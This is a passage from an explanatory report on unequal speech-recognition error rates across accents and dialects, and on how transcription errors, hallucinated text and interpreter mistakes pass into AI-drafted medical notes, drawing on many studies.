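Training data alone may not explain these gaps. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026) examined encoders that had learned from untranscribed recordings. The researchers attached a very simple text decoder to each layer of each encoder and measured its errors on English speech. Error rates were higher for non-native speakers and children from the first layer onwards. The pattern was much the same for an encoder trained only on French and for one trained on 53 languages. Because the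 French-only encoder had not been exposed to native English speakers, the researchers suspect that some groups' speech is harder to model whatever the training data. However, the decoders still had to learn English, and if most of their training material came from native speakers, they may have favoured native pronunciation.

### Pronunciations matched to the wrong word

To separate pronunciation from wording, Garg and colleagues also compared error rates on only the two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both groups' recordings. Before fine-tuning, the error rate on those phrases was 2.1% for African American English and 1.2% for other speech. Afterwards it was 1.8% and 1.3%. Because the words were the same, the remaining difference comes from pronunciation or recording quality. In one example, the original system transcribed "car" as "cough".

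The most detailed work on particular sounds concerns Appalachian English, a dialect many Americans look down on. For *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) recorded people from eastern Tennessee and a comparison group from central Pennsylvania reading the same two texts. They ran the recordings through DARLA, a tool linguists use to transcribe speech and measure vowels, and compared the vowels it recognised with those the speakers intended. DARLA made more vowel errors on the Tennessee speakers.

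Researchers examined the errors one pair at a time and found that 50.2% of those in the Tennessee recordings reflected the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of changes that has made several vowels in Southern speech sound different from those in other American accents. Many Southerners pronounce "ride" more like "rahd". Appalachian speakers often do the same before sounds like "t" and "s", so "nice" comes out close to "nahs". A recogniser that relies on the usual vowel to identify "nice" may choose another word.

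The design rules out differences in wording, and the errors follow a pattern that linguists had described independently, so pronunciation is a convincing cause. The size of the effect in modern products is much less certain, because DARLA is a weak recogniser. In *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), its word error rate was 59.5% for Southern speakers from the Appalachian region and 47.2% for speakers from further north. A recogniser with error rates that high will confuse neighbouring vowels for many reasons. Lai has since spot-checked a newer type of system, and the results suggest that the errors persist, according to a notice for her December 2026 webinar, the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors*.

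A wrong vowel also doesn't always produce a wrong word, because the decoder can often recover a word like "nice" from the rest of the sentence. This may partly explain why Scott and colleagues, who counted errors by whole word in their Pacific Northwest audit, could match only a few errors to pronunciation features.

Asking speakers to talk differently may not help much. Lai compared the recognition errors with interviews in which the same speakers described their attitudes to their accent. Among those who said they adjusted or suppressed it, the errors still came largely from vowel shifts. The analysis is exploratory, but it fits linguists' general belief that speakers can avoid a stigmatised word more easily than they can change how they pronounce a vowel.

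### Nine models on the same recordings

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, by Srishti Ginjala and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to trace unequal errors to software design. They ran nine open models on about 43,000 short English recordings. Roughly 26,500 came from Fair-speech, in which, by their account, everyone read the same prompted sentences. The rest came from Common Voice, a public collection in which volunteers read sentences aloud and report their own accents.

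The models have three designs. Wav2Vec2 has no language model and converts sound directly into letters. Whisper, tested in three sizes, has a decoder that learned which wordings are likely by training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The other five models connect an encoder to a large language model already trained on text alone. Ginjala and colleagues suspected that this last design might be the least fair, because a model trained heavily on standard written English could shift its transcripts of other dialects towards it.

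| Model | Language model | White speakers | Black speakers | Ratio | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | None | 26.3% | 41.6% | 1.6 | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Whisper-small | Learned from transcripts | 10.5% | 18.6% | 1.8 | 11.5% | 17.6% |
| Whisper-medium | Learned from transcripts | 9.8% | 12.4% | 1.3 | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 9.4% | 10.2% | 1.1 | 7.5% | 19.0% |
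| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | Pretrained on text | 3.0% | 11.0% | 3.7 | 7.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Pretrained on text | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.0 | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Pretrained on text | 4.9% | 11.7% | 2.4 | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | Pretrained on text | 10.0% | 13.4% | 1.3 | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | Pretrained on text | 7.6% | 12.1% | 1.6 | 10.6% | 12.9% |

The figures by ethnicity come from Fair-speech and those by accent from Common Voice. Of the seven ethnic groups in Fair-speech, Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine models. The difference between Black and white speakers was statistically significant on eight of them. On the ninth, the largest Whisper model, the difference was less than a percentage point and could be due to chance.

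Ginjala and colleagues conclude that language-model decoders do not widen racial gaps. They base this on the ratio of the worst-served ethnic group's error rate to the best-served group's, which was 2.3 for the larger Granite model and 3.1 to 4.0 for the Whisper models. But Whisper served Asian speakers best, so this ratio doesn't compare Black speakers with white speakers. The Black–white ratio was 2.4 to 3.7 for the three models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, well above that of any version of Whisper. The two Granite models were within Whisper's range. A pretrained language model evidently doesn't have to widen the Black–white gap, but because the developers used different training recordings, the comparison can't show whether it did so in the Qwen-based models.

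Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of all nine models, 8.5%, but that was three times its rate for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call this the highest relative gap, although the smaller Qwen3 model has a higher one. On these results, a clinic that replaced Whisper-large-v3 with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B would go from about 102 to 85 errors per 1,000 words for Black patients, and from about 94 to 28 for white patients. The clinic should probably still switch, because transcripts would improve for both groups.

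How hard a group's speech was to recognize also depended on the model. In Fair-speech, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group on Whisper-large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest on Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). Both models transcribed the same recordings, so nothing about those voices makes them hard for every system.

### Compressed audio

A few seconds of speech produce a long stream of numbers, so to save processing time, some systems condense it before it reaches the decoder. Granite condenses it heavily, Canary moderately and Qwen3-ASR only a little. Ginjala and colleagues argue that heavy compression removes fine phonetic detail a system needs to handle unfamiliar accents.

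Researchers compared one model of about two billion parameters from each of the Qwen3-ASR, Canary and Granite families. The ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accents was 1.8 for Qwen3-ASR, 2.0 for Canary and 3.3 for Granite, in line with the theory. Much of that ordering depends on the best-served accents, though. Granite's ratio is high largely because its error rate was only 3.1% on Canadian speakers, who contributed just 99 recordings. Between Indian and US accents, which had far more recordings, the ratio was 1.35 for Qwen3-ASR and about 1.2 for Canary and Granite, so Qwen3-ASR had the widest relative gap even though it compressed least.

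Tests on damaged recordings support the theory somewhat better. When the researchers blanked out 30% of each Fair-speech recording, about half of the extra words from the Granite models were repetitive loops, compared with 30% for Canary and 3% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. But these models differ in much besides compression, so a convincing test would train one model several times on the same data with different amounts of compression.

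### Text that nobody said

A decoder like Whisper's predicts each word from both the sound and the words it has already written. When the sound is weak or unfamiliar, the earlier words have more influence, and the decoder can produce fluent text with no basis in the recording.

On Indian accents, for example, larger versions of Whisper substituted wrong words less often, at rates of 12.9% for the small model, 10.0% for the medium and 8.3% for the large. But the rate of extra words fell from 3.2% to 1.5% and then rose to 9.62%, half of the large model's errors. This brought the large model's total error rate to 19.0%, worse than the small model's 17.6%. Without the extra words, it would have been about 9%, the lowest of the three. On US accents, the large model's rate of extra words was under 1%.

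Of the 495 extra words, 43% were repetitive loops, 48% were mostly harmless function words, and 9% changed the meaning. In one recording the speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", but the transcript had "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which a reader would have no reason to doubt.

The finding that the largest model did worse than the smallest is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the large model's error rate on Indian accents runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, because the model produced long runs of invented text on a few recordings. The small model's error rate is well inside that range. On the same recordings, extra words stayed below 3.1% for all five models with pretrained language models, so a stronger language model doesn't necessarily produce more invented text.

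Ginjala and colleagues also tested the models on noise, echo, blanked-out audio and added silence, each at three levels, in 216 runs. Blanking out 30% of the audio narrowed the relative gaps between ethnic groups on every model because everyone's transcripts became bad. Added silence did more to widen accent gaps. When the researchers inserted a pause a quarter as long as the recording at a random point in each one, Whisper-small's error rate on African accents rose about fourfold, while its rate on Canadian accents barely changed. The ratio between the error rates for the worst-served and best-served accents rose from 3.2 to 15.

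That jump probably reflects a few runaway transcripts more than African accents in general, since there were only 51 such recordings and the effect almost disappeared with longer pauses. On Whisper-large-v3, the longest pauses raised the error rate for speakers from England from 7.7% to 30.4% and lowered it for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5%. Pauses clearly trigger invented text, but which accent is most affected seems to depend on the model and the length of the pause. Noise could also affect accents differently. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest accent gap on clean recordings, but with moderate background noise its error rate on Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate on Canadian accents fell slightly.

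Pauses are a bigger problem for people who naturally pause for longer. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and four colleagues, tested Whisper on more than 13,000 recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with aphasia and by comparison speakers. According to Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful because they added violence, made false associations about people, or implied false authority. Invented text was more common in transcripts of people with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer.

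Even at a rate of one transcript in a hundred, invented text is more dangerous than most recognition errors because it reads well and barely affects the average word error rate.

### What has changed since "Careless Whisper"

*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper-large-v3 on 8,732 clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music, and the model produced text for 99.97% of them. More than half of these outputs were just the word "so", which would do little harm in a medical note, but 8.5% were longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words). A recogniser without Whisper's kind of decoder produced text for only 13.5% of the clips.

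The researchers then switched off attention heads in Whisper's decoder one at a time. These components determine how much weight each earlier word gets when the decoder chooses the next. Switching off three of the twenty heads in each layer cut the rate from 99.97% to 24.1%. The audio and the encoder stayed the same, so this is some of the clearest evidence that the decoder itself is a cause. The change also made ordinary transcription worse, raising the word error rate on audiobooks from 2.1% to 3.6%.

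Retraining only those three heads on recordings without speech worked better. Invented output fell to 15.5%, and the audiobook error rate rose only to 2.2%. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way eliminated invented text but led to an error rate of 100% on real speech. The tests used street noise and audiobooks, so it isn't clear how much retraining the three heads would help someone with aphasia.

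Zolkepli found a similar trade-off in five versions of Whisper. The version least likely to write words over silence, a Malay adaptation, transcribed only 41% of short phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 70% for Whisper-large-v3. He then trained the model on silence, noise, and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, so that it would learn to write them only when they were spoken. The best resulting model wrote words for one of 42 silent clips instead of 26, and transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings that contained no voice, it still wrote words almost half the time, down from nearly always.

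Whisper remains widely used. According to Zolkepli, Whisper-large-v3 gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, eight times as many as its nearest open rival, mainly because it covers 99 languages and has a permissive licence. Other developers train their own models on Whisper's transcripts. They usually filter out invented text first, but Zolkepli argues that this filtering leaves the new model with no examples where the right answer is to write nothing.

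Products can also remove silent stretches before transcription, using software that detects whether anyone is speaking. Wang and colleagues point out that one popular detector correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a set of environmental sounds. The detector could also cut out quiet speech, so the transcript would be missing a sentence instead of containing an invented one.

### Will better models close the gap?

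Many people expect the problem to shrink as developers add data and build bigger models. The best evidence is Whisper, whose error rate for Black speakers fell from 18.6% in the small version to 10.2% in the large one, while the gap with white speakers narrowed from eight percentage points to less than one. If a patient's notes contain fewer errors, it may not matter much to him that someone else's improved faster.

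Increasing model size has not had the same effect everywhere. The larger Granite model had lower error rates than the smaller one for both Black and white speakers, but the gap between the two groups grew from about 3.5 to 4.5 points. Both models have the same encoder, which suggests that a bigger language model can't recover what the encoder misses. Ginjala and colleagues used carefully read sentences, which are easier to recognize than conversation. Metzger and colleagues tested a wider range of systems and accents, and found that the gap shrank significantly over time in only two of eight sets of recordings.

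In the encoders that Herron and colleagues tested, the layers that were best for recognising speech also had close to the largest differences between groups. Fine-tuning made the models more accurate overall but hardly changed these differences, even with a technique designed to remove information about the speaker's group. If this is right, developers would have to change how they train encoders in the first place, which costs far more than fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data may have been the problem. Herron and colleagues used general English recordings from Common Voice, whereas Garg and colleagues narrowed the gap by fine-tuning on speech from the group that the model served badly.

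Targeted fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on other kinds of speech. *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* (2026) describes six versions of Whisper fine-tuned on 344 hours of Southern conversation from 1969 to 1983. OpenAI's original versions were generally still more accurate on the read sentences in Common Voice. One of the Malay adaptations in Zolkepli's tests matched Whisper-large-v3's 3.5% error rate on English audiobooks. But across 58 languages, its typical error rate, counted letter by letter, was 105%, compared with about 10% for the version it came from. A hospital that tested it only in English would not have noticed the problem until a patient spoke another language.

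Developers can probably fix most faults they look for, as they have begun to do with invented text. Amazon and Google each narrowed a gap with little or no harm to other customers, after identifying the speakers their software served badly. A general improvement is much less likely to narrow such a gap by itself. Based on Ginjala's tests, a clinic that moved from the small to the large version of Whisper would have cut the error rate by 45% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, and might have made the transcripts of its Indian patients worse.

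## How a transcription error gets into a summary

Most transcription errors do no harm. A transcript of a ten-minute visit can contain dozens of wrong words and still lead to an accurate note, because the summariser leaves most of them out or infers the intended meaning. A few errors change the meaning of the note. Their number depends on how often a recognition error changes something important that a speaker said, and how often the summariser then includes that change in the note.

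### Consequential errors

A program can count word errors, but someone has to judge which are consequential, meaning they would change what a reader believes or does. This depends on the reader, since a misheard street name may matter a great deal to a detective and not at all to a cardiologist. Harrington and colleagues describe Harrington's earlier scheme, which sorted substituted words into "minor" and "potentially major" ones. The word "potentially" is sensible because the effect of a wrong word depends on its context.

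In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two eye doctors made this judgement by comparing 298 patient statements with automatic transcripts that differed from them. Of these statements, 123 came from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery, in which patients spoke to an automated agent from Ufonia, a company that employs several of the researchers. The other 175 came from mock GP consultations. The doctors also saw the previous few turns of each conversation. For each statement, they decided whether reading the transcript alone "would have changed your understanding of the patient's clinical condition", and if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

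The doctors' instructions classed the impact as significant if, for example, a patient says her eye is "not painful, just a bit gritty" and the transcript reads "it's painful". An example of minimal impact was a transcript wrongly suggesting that an occasional smoker also vapes. The doctors gave the same rating 79% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Most disagreements were about whether an error had minimal impact or none. In the final ratings, most errors had no impact.

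Word error rate tracked these ratings poorly. The correlation between them was about 0.21 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two put every statement in the same order. Two of the mock consultations show why:

- A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat" but could feel something in the lips. The software wrote "not so". The error rate for the whole answer was only 12%, but a doctor reading it could no longer rule out a life-threatening allergic reaction.
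- A patient who was asked about nausea said "been feeling fine actually", and the software wrote "it's sitting fine actually". The error rate was 33% and the meaning survived.

Measures designed to capture meaning did better, but the best of them reached only about 0.42. BERTScore, a widely used measure of similarity in meaning, scored the dangerous "not so" transcript higher (0.97) than the harmless one (0.89).

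The weak correlation partly reflects how the researchers chose the statements. They left out every statement the software had transcribed perfectly, since those cannot have any clinical impact, and deliberately included many with high error rates, so the average word error rate was 51%. Across a whole visit, word error rate would probably track clinical impact better. The study is good evidence that a hospital cannot use word error rate to identify which of its flawed passages are dangerous, but much weaker evidence about whether a system with a 5% error rate is safer than one with 15%.

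Ellis and colleagues also optimised instructions for a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the errors. On 50 statements set aside for testing, its ratings matched the agreed ones 90% of the time, compared with 94% and 80% for the two doctors' first ratings. A tool like this could make it affordable to count consequential errors separately for each group of speakers, if someone first checked its ratings for each group.

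The share of errors that matter also depends on the subject of the conversation. *PAREDA* (2026) tested the smallest version of Whisper on researchers with various accents discussing their work. The model got 35 of 117 occurrences of technical terms wrong (30%), against 62 of 966 occurrences of grammatical words (6%). Grammatical words still made up the largest category of errors because they are so common. Many of these errors are harmless, but an error in a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

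### What a summariser can do with an error

Suppose the man with stomach pain says "I have not had the pain since last Monday" and the software writes "I have hot add the pain since last Monday". The summariser could do five things:

| Outcome | Resulting note |
|---|---|
| Repair the error | No pain since last Monday. |
| Drop the passage | Stomach pain. |
| Copy the error | "Hot add" pain since last Monday. |
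| Smooth it into fluent false text | Burning pain since last Monday. |
| Add to it | Burning pain since last Monday, worse after meals. |

*AI_LectureNote* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that uses a language model to turn transcripts of Korean–English medical lectures into readable study notes. In a lecture on anthrax, Whisper had written "Annihilation", and the model corrected it to "Inhalation". It could do so because the rest of the lecture made the subject clear and people can catch anthrax by inhaling spores. Elsewhere the model kept a transcription error, "lipocyte" (a fat cell) instead of "lymphocyte" (a white blood cell). It also added ibuprofen to a passage about hearing damage, although the lecturer had not mentioned the drug.

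Leaving out unclear details is the cautious response to a bad transcript. *SAUCE* (2026) compared summaries of a Spanish phone call made from accurate text with summaries made after automatic transcription and translation. A man described as "buying a car and learning to drive" in the first was described as planning to buy a car in the second. The broad description of the call stayed accurate but became more generic. In medical notes, omissions are the most common fault. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five AI scribes in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors, though many of them probably had nothing to do with the transcript.

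Smoothing can produce much stranger results. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had a language model correct transcripts of medical dictation. Whisper had transcribed "oxiconazole", an antifungal, as "oxyconosol", and the model changed this to "oxycontin", the brand name of an opioid. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe a case at a Dutch hospital where the heart drug nebivolol became "patient rapporteert geen lol" ("patient reports no fun"). The recogniser had probably transcribed the drug's name as "geen lol", and the summariser then added "patient rapporteert", as is usual in a note.

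Smoothed errors are the hardest to spot because the summariser removes the sign of a mistake. A doctor who reads "hot add" knows the transcript is wrong and can ask the patient or play the recording. "Burning pain since last Monday" is correct English, sounds like something a patient with stomach trouble would say, and fits under the right heading. The summariser produced it because it was likely in that context. Omissions are also easy to miss, but the doctor can sometimes catch one by noticing that the note doesn't answer a question she remembers asking. This check doesn't catch a smoothed error, because the note does contain an answer, though a wrong one. Meijer and de Jong were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and found this habit unsafe with AI drafts.

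Recognisers can also turn errors into fluent text before the transcript reaches the summariser. In the dictation tests, Whisper transcribed "seizure" as "see you soon". The language model did not correct this when it had only the text, but did when it also had the audio.

A summariser can also introduce errors into a correct transcript. Kudryavtsev and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own transcripts. Without the audio, it introduced errors into 13% of the perfect transcripts of English medical dictation, and into 16% and 32% of those from two sets of Russian recordings. In one case it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, it introduced errors into between 1% and 3%. Some of the changes affected only spelling, and the instructions with and without audio differed, so the audio may not explain the whole difference. Another model,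 Voxtral, rarely edited anything and showed no consistent pattern. On the medical recordings, Gemini's new errors barely affected the average word error rate because its corrections elsewhere offset them.

Correcting a transcript is simpler than writing a note, and a summariser has more freedom to rephrase. In the lecture tests, 34 of 282 sentences lost or changed their meaning after rewriting, and 36 did when the researchers used a newer recogniser. Several statements about direction, such as whether a level was too high or too low, were right in every raw transcript and wrong after rewriting. But the pilot covered only four lectures, and one of the developers did all the labelling.

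### A simple model

A rough estimate of how many transcription errors reach a summary multiplies four numbers:

Errors in the summary = words spoken × word error rate × consequential share × pass-through rate

The consequential share is the fraction of word errors that are consequential, and the pass-through rate is the fraction of those consequential errors that reach the finished summary. Copied and smoothed errors pass through, while repaired ones do not. Dropping a passage leaves both the false statement and the true one out of the note, so anyone measuring the rate has to decide beforehand how to count dropped passages.

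A ten-minute visit might contain 1,500 words. Suppose 4% of word errors are consequential and 60% of those reach the note. These two percentages are illustrative, since no one has measured them for ordinary medical visits.

| Word error rate | Word errors | Consequential errors | Errors in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 15% | 225 | 9 | 5.4 |

The speaker with three times the word error rate ends up with three times as many errors in the note. This is only true because the table uses the same consequential share and the same pass-through rate for both speakers. If either factor differs between groups, the ratio changes:

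| Speaker with a 15% word error rate | Consequential share | Pass-through rate | Errors in the summary | Ratio to the 5% speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other speaker | 4% | 60% | 5.4 | 3 |
| Extra errors mostly on fillers | 2% | 60% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Extra errors mostly on key words | 6% | 60% | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Summariser repairs less | 4% | 80% | 7.2 | 4 |

Speakers who often say "um" may have many extra errors that do no harm, while a patient whose accent mainly affects drug names would have few extra errors, but harmful ones. The share of transcription errors that reach the summary probably rises with the word error rate, because the summariser uses the surrounding words to correct a wrong one, and at higher error rates more of those words are wrong too. The ratio between groups' error rates would then be larger in the summaries than in the transcripts.

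The doctor's share of the conversation, however, narrows the gap between patients. If she speaks 900 of the 1,500 words with a 5% error rate and the patient speaks the other 600 with a 15% error rate, the visit has 135 word errors instead of 225. The note then has about 3.2 errors, 1.8 times as many as for a patient with a 5% rate.

The model doesn't cover errors that the summariser makes by itself, like "loss of hearing", or words that the software transcribed correctly but attributed to the wrong person. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors described drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's, or included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy that took place when a nurse came into the room.

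### How often errors get through

There is evidence that sometimes very few transcription errors reach the summary. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews two rounds of CHiME, a competition to transcribe conversations recorded by distant microphones. The researchers had a language model summarise the competitors' transcripts, and the summaries were almost equally good whichever system had produced the transcript. Only one of their measures of summary quality correlated even moderately with transcription errors. They concluded that summarisation was too robust to these errors to be a useful test of transcription.

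This is an argument against worrying too much about word error rates, but it has two problems. People in meetings tend to return to the same points, so a summariser has several chances to get each one right, and a general score for a summary may hardly change if one fact in it is false. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) illustrates the second problem. Summaries of English conversations in healthcare and other settings were about as similar to the reference summaries whether they came from machine or human transcripts, but when a language model rated them, those from machine transcripts often scored lower, by 2 to 5 points on average.

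When a speaker says something only once, a language model has less context for correcting a transcription error. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested language models on spoken questions with background noise, where one wrong character could change a question's meaning. Some models answered better than others, but recognition errors lowered their performance by about the same amount, so a better model did not recover much of what the transcript had lost. Adding a disclaimer to the prompt lowered the share of exactly correct answers for two models and raised it by less than a percentage point for the third. A patient's only mention of an allergy is more like one of these short questions than like a theme in a meeting, although the test used synthetic voices.

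### Noise and unsafe notes

The clearest experiment on transcription errors in medical notes is by Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in a second paper titled *Beyond WER*. They added noise to 272 recordings (about 52 hours) of simulated consultations with scripted patient symptoms. They then transcribed the recordings with Whisper-large-v3 and had a language model (Qwen3-235B) turn each transcript into a structured note. They kept the model, instructions and settings the same, so any change in a note came from the change in the transcript.

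Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored each note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that doctors had checked. Notes that scored 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, for example because they left out a warning sign or gave a wrong number.

| Recording | Word error rate | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Mild steady noise | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| Moderate steady noise | 18.0% | 25.7% |
| Heavy steady noise | 20.6% | 40.4% |
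| Heavy background speech | 54.7% | 91.5% |

Mild steady noise, such as office or traffic noise, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 points, but the number of unsafe notes rose from 37 to 74. Some of the lost words were very important. In one example, a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless was recorded as managing three or four steps. In another, the software dropped the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the note recorded a rash that the patient had denied. Even with clean audio, the transcript reversed the presence or absence of at least one finding in about 19% of the consultations.

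The 0.71 points are a net figure, which makes the effect look more mysterious than it is. Noise can cause new errors in some places while the software happens to do better in others, so two transcripts with almost the same error rate can contain quite different mistakes. For every 100 additional word errors, Jiang and colleagues calculated that 273 new false or missing facts appeared in the notes with mild steady noise, 78 with heavy steady noise and 11 with heavy background speech. A figure above 100 is impossible in the simple model, and the net count probably explains much of it. The other two figures still differ widely. The researchers suggest that louder noise adds many word errors that each matter little, whereas the few that steady noise causes include important ones, such as lost negations.

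If the number of note errors per word error can differ about sevenfold between types of noise, it could also differ between accents. But the experiment tested only noise and did not compare groups of speakers. Nobody knows whether a recogniser that performs poorly on an accent makes errors more like those from steady noise or those from background speech.

The researchers also tried a remedy on the noisiest recordings. The language model had to attach a quotation from the transcript to every safety-critical statement in its draft. A second pass by the same model removed anything the transcript didn't support. An ordinary program then discarded any quotation that wasn't in the transcript word for word, and left the field blank if no evidence remained. The share of unsafe notes fell from 40.4% to 33.5% with heavy steady noise, and from 91.5% to 71.0% with heavy background speech.

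This remedy works against smoothed and added text, because neither has a matching quotation. It cannot catch a copied error. If the transcript wrongly reads "I have had the pain since last Monday", the note can quote it exactly and still be wrong. The blank fields are also a drawback, probably a larger one for patients whose speech the software transcribes badly, since more of what they said would lack a usable quotation.

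### Errors from interpreters

When a patient and doctor don't share a language, the interpreter can also introduce errors. More than 26 million people in the US prefer to use a language other than English. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenarios in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students acted them out as patient, doctor and interpreter, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial AI scribes in August 2025.

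| Interpreter's errors that reached the note | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| In what the patient said | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In what the doctor said | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The scribes heard both the original speech and the interpretation, but their notes mostly followed the English, which meant the doctor's own words and the interpreter's version of the patient's. When a patient said that his throat itched and the interpreter said it was burning, both notes recorded a burning throat. Scribe A did recover a few details from the Spanish, including a child's wheezing, which the interpreter had left out.

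Training mostly on English may explain part of the pattern, but the researchers also suggest that the software may give more weight to the doctor's speech. They had only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the scribes had failed to transcribe the Spanish or the summarisers had left it out.

Some of the mistakes are hard to classify. A patient said he didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in his ear, but the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. Scribe A then wrote that he had "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said. In another scenario, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient answered no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. Rabotin and colleagues counted these cases as errors that got through. Without them, the rates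 are 70% and 100% for patients' words, and 20% and 10% for doctors' words.

An accurate note can also hide an interpreter's mistake. The doctor advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes contained the doctor's version, so a later reader would not know that the patient had been told to take 50% more.

With ten errors on each side, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between patients and doctors is large and appeared in both products. An interpreter's mistake also differs from a recognition error because it is usually a clear, complete sentence, with no sign of an error for the summariser to detect. If recognition errors did follow the same pattern, the doctor's large share of the conversation would protect patients less than it seems to. At scribe A's rates of 80% and 30%, the note from the 1,500-word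 visit would have about 1.5 errors for a patient with a 5% word error rate and 3.4 for one with 15%, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 1.8.

### Dialect grammar

Summarisers can also change the meaning of words that the recogniser got right. Notes are normally in standard English, so a summariser has to translate what a patient says in another dialect. This is harmless if the meaning stays the same, but some dialect grammar has no exact standard equivalent.

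In African American English, "be" can mark something that happens repeatedly. "He be coughing" means that he coughs regularly, while "he is coughing" means that he is coughing now. "Been" can place an event in the distant past. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example "They been left", which means that they left long ago. Changing this to "they have been left" would make it mean that someone left them. In a clinic, "I been quit smoking" means that the patient quit a long time ago. A note with only "has quit smoking" would omit how long ago he quit, which matters most for his current risk.

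Many speakers also use more than one negative for a single denial, as in "I ain't had no pain". A summariser that treated the two negatives as cancelling out would record pain. But the extra negative may protect the speaker from recognition errors. If the software drops the "no", the transcript still contains a denial, whereas dropping the only "not" from a standard sentence reverses its meaning.

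Current language models are fairly good at noticing this grammar. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) tested how well models identified five features, including "be" for repeated actions and multiple negatives, in 100 excerpts from interviews with African American speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning found 98% of the features that a linguist had marked, and 85% of those it reported were correct. Without reasoning it found 91%, but more than 40% of its reports were false alarms. GPT-4.1 mini made about as many false alarms and found fewer real cases.

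The models could recognise African American English grammar, but when they had to continue the conversation, all of them used less of it than the speakers did. The model that detected it best used it least. This matters mainly when the meaning changes too, and De Timmerman and colleagues cite an earlier test by Deas and others in which models asked to convert between African American and mainstream English routinely failed to preserve meaning and tone.

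Models prefer standard English even without being asked to use it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models the beginnings of tweets by African American users and compared the probabilities each model assigned to a continuation in the same dialect and one in standard English. All six assigned a higher probability to the standard version, and the preference was strongest for multiple negatives. The results were less uniform when the models had to choose between the two versions in a multiple-choice question, where Gemma 3 chose the dialect version 63% of the time.

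The same study offers limited evidence that dialect can affect how models interpret meaning. The researchers had the models label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, in the original dialect and in a standard English translation. To exclude most translation errors, they kept only tweets whose label stayed the same when another model translated them into standard English and back. Depending on the model, between 13% and 48% of these tweets still had different labels in the two dialects. Labelling the mood of a tweet is very different from summarising a medical history, but a summariser makes similar judgements when it decides whether a patient is worried or in severe pain.

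Instructions may not be enough to prevent the rewriting. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), language models made personal stories more uniform whether the prompt asked them to "improve" the text or only to "rewrite" it. Asking them to preserve the writer's voice stopped them from adding flourishes, but did less to stop them from removing contractions, first-person phrasing and small grammatical words. In African American English, those small words include "be" and "been". Models also differ in how often they use "ain't". *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o strongly avoided the word, while Llama used it more than people did in a comparison with tweets.

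These studies all gave the models written text, and none had a model write a clinical note. In an AI scribe, the speech recogniser may change "he be coughing" to "he's been coughing" or "he'd be coughing" before the summariser receives the text. The summariser could then neither misread the dialect grammar nor translate it correctly.

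## Whether finished notes are worse for some speakers

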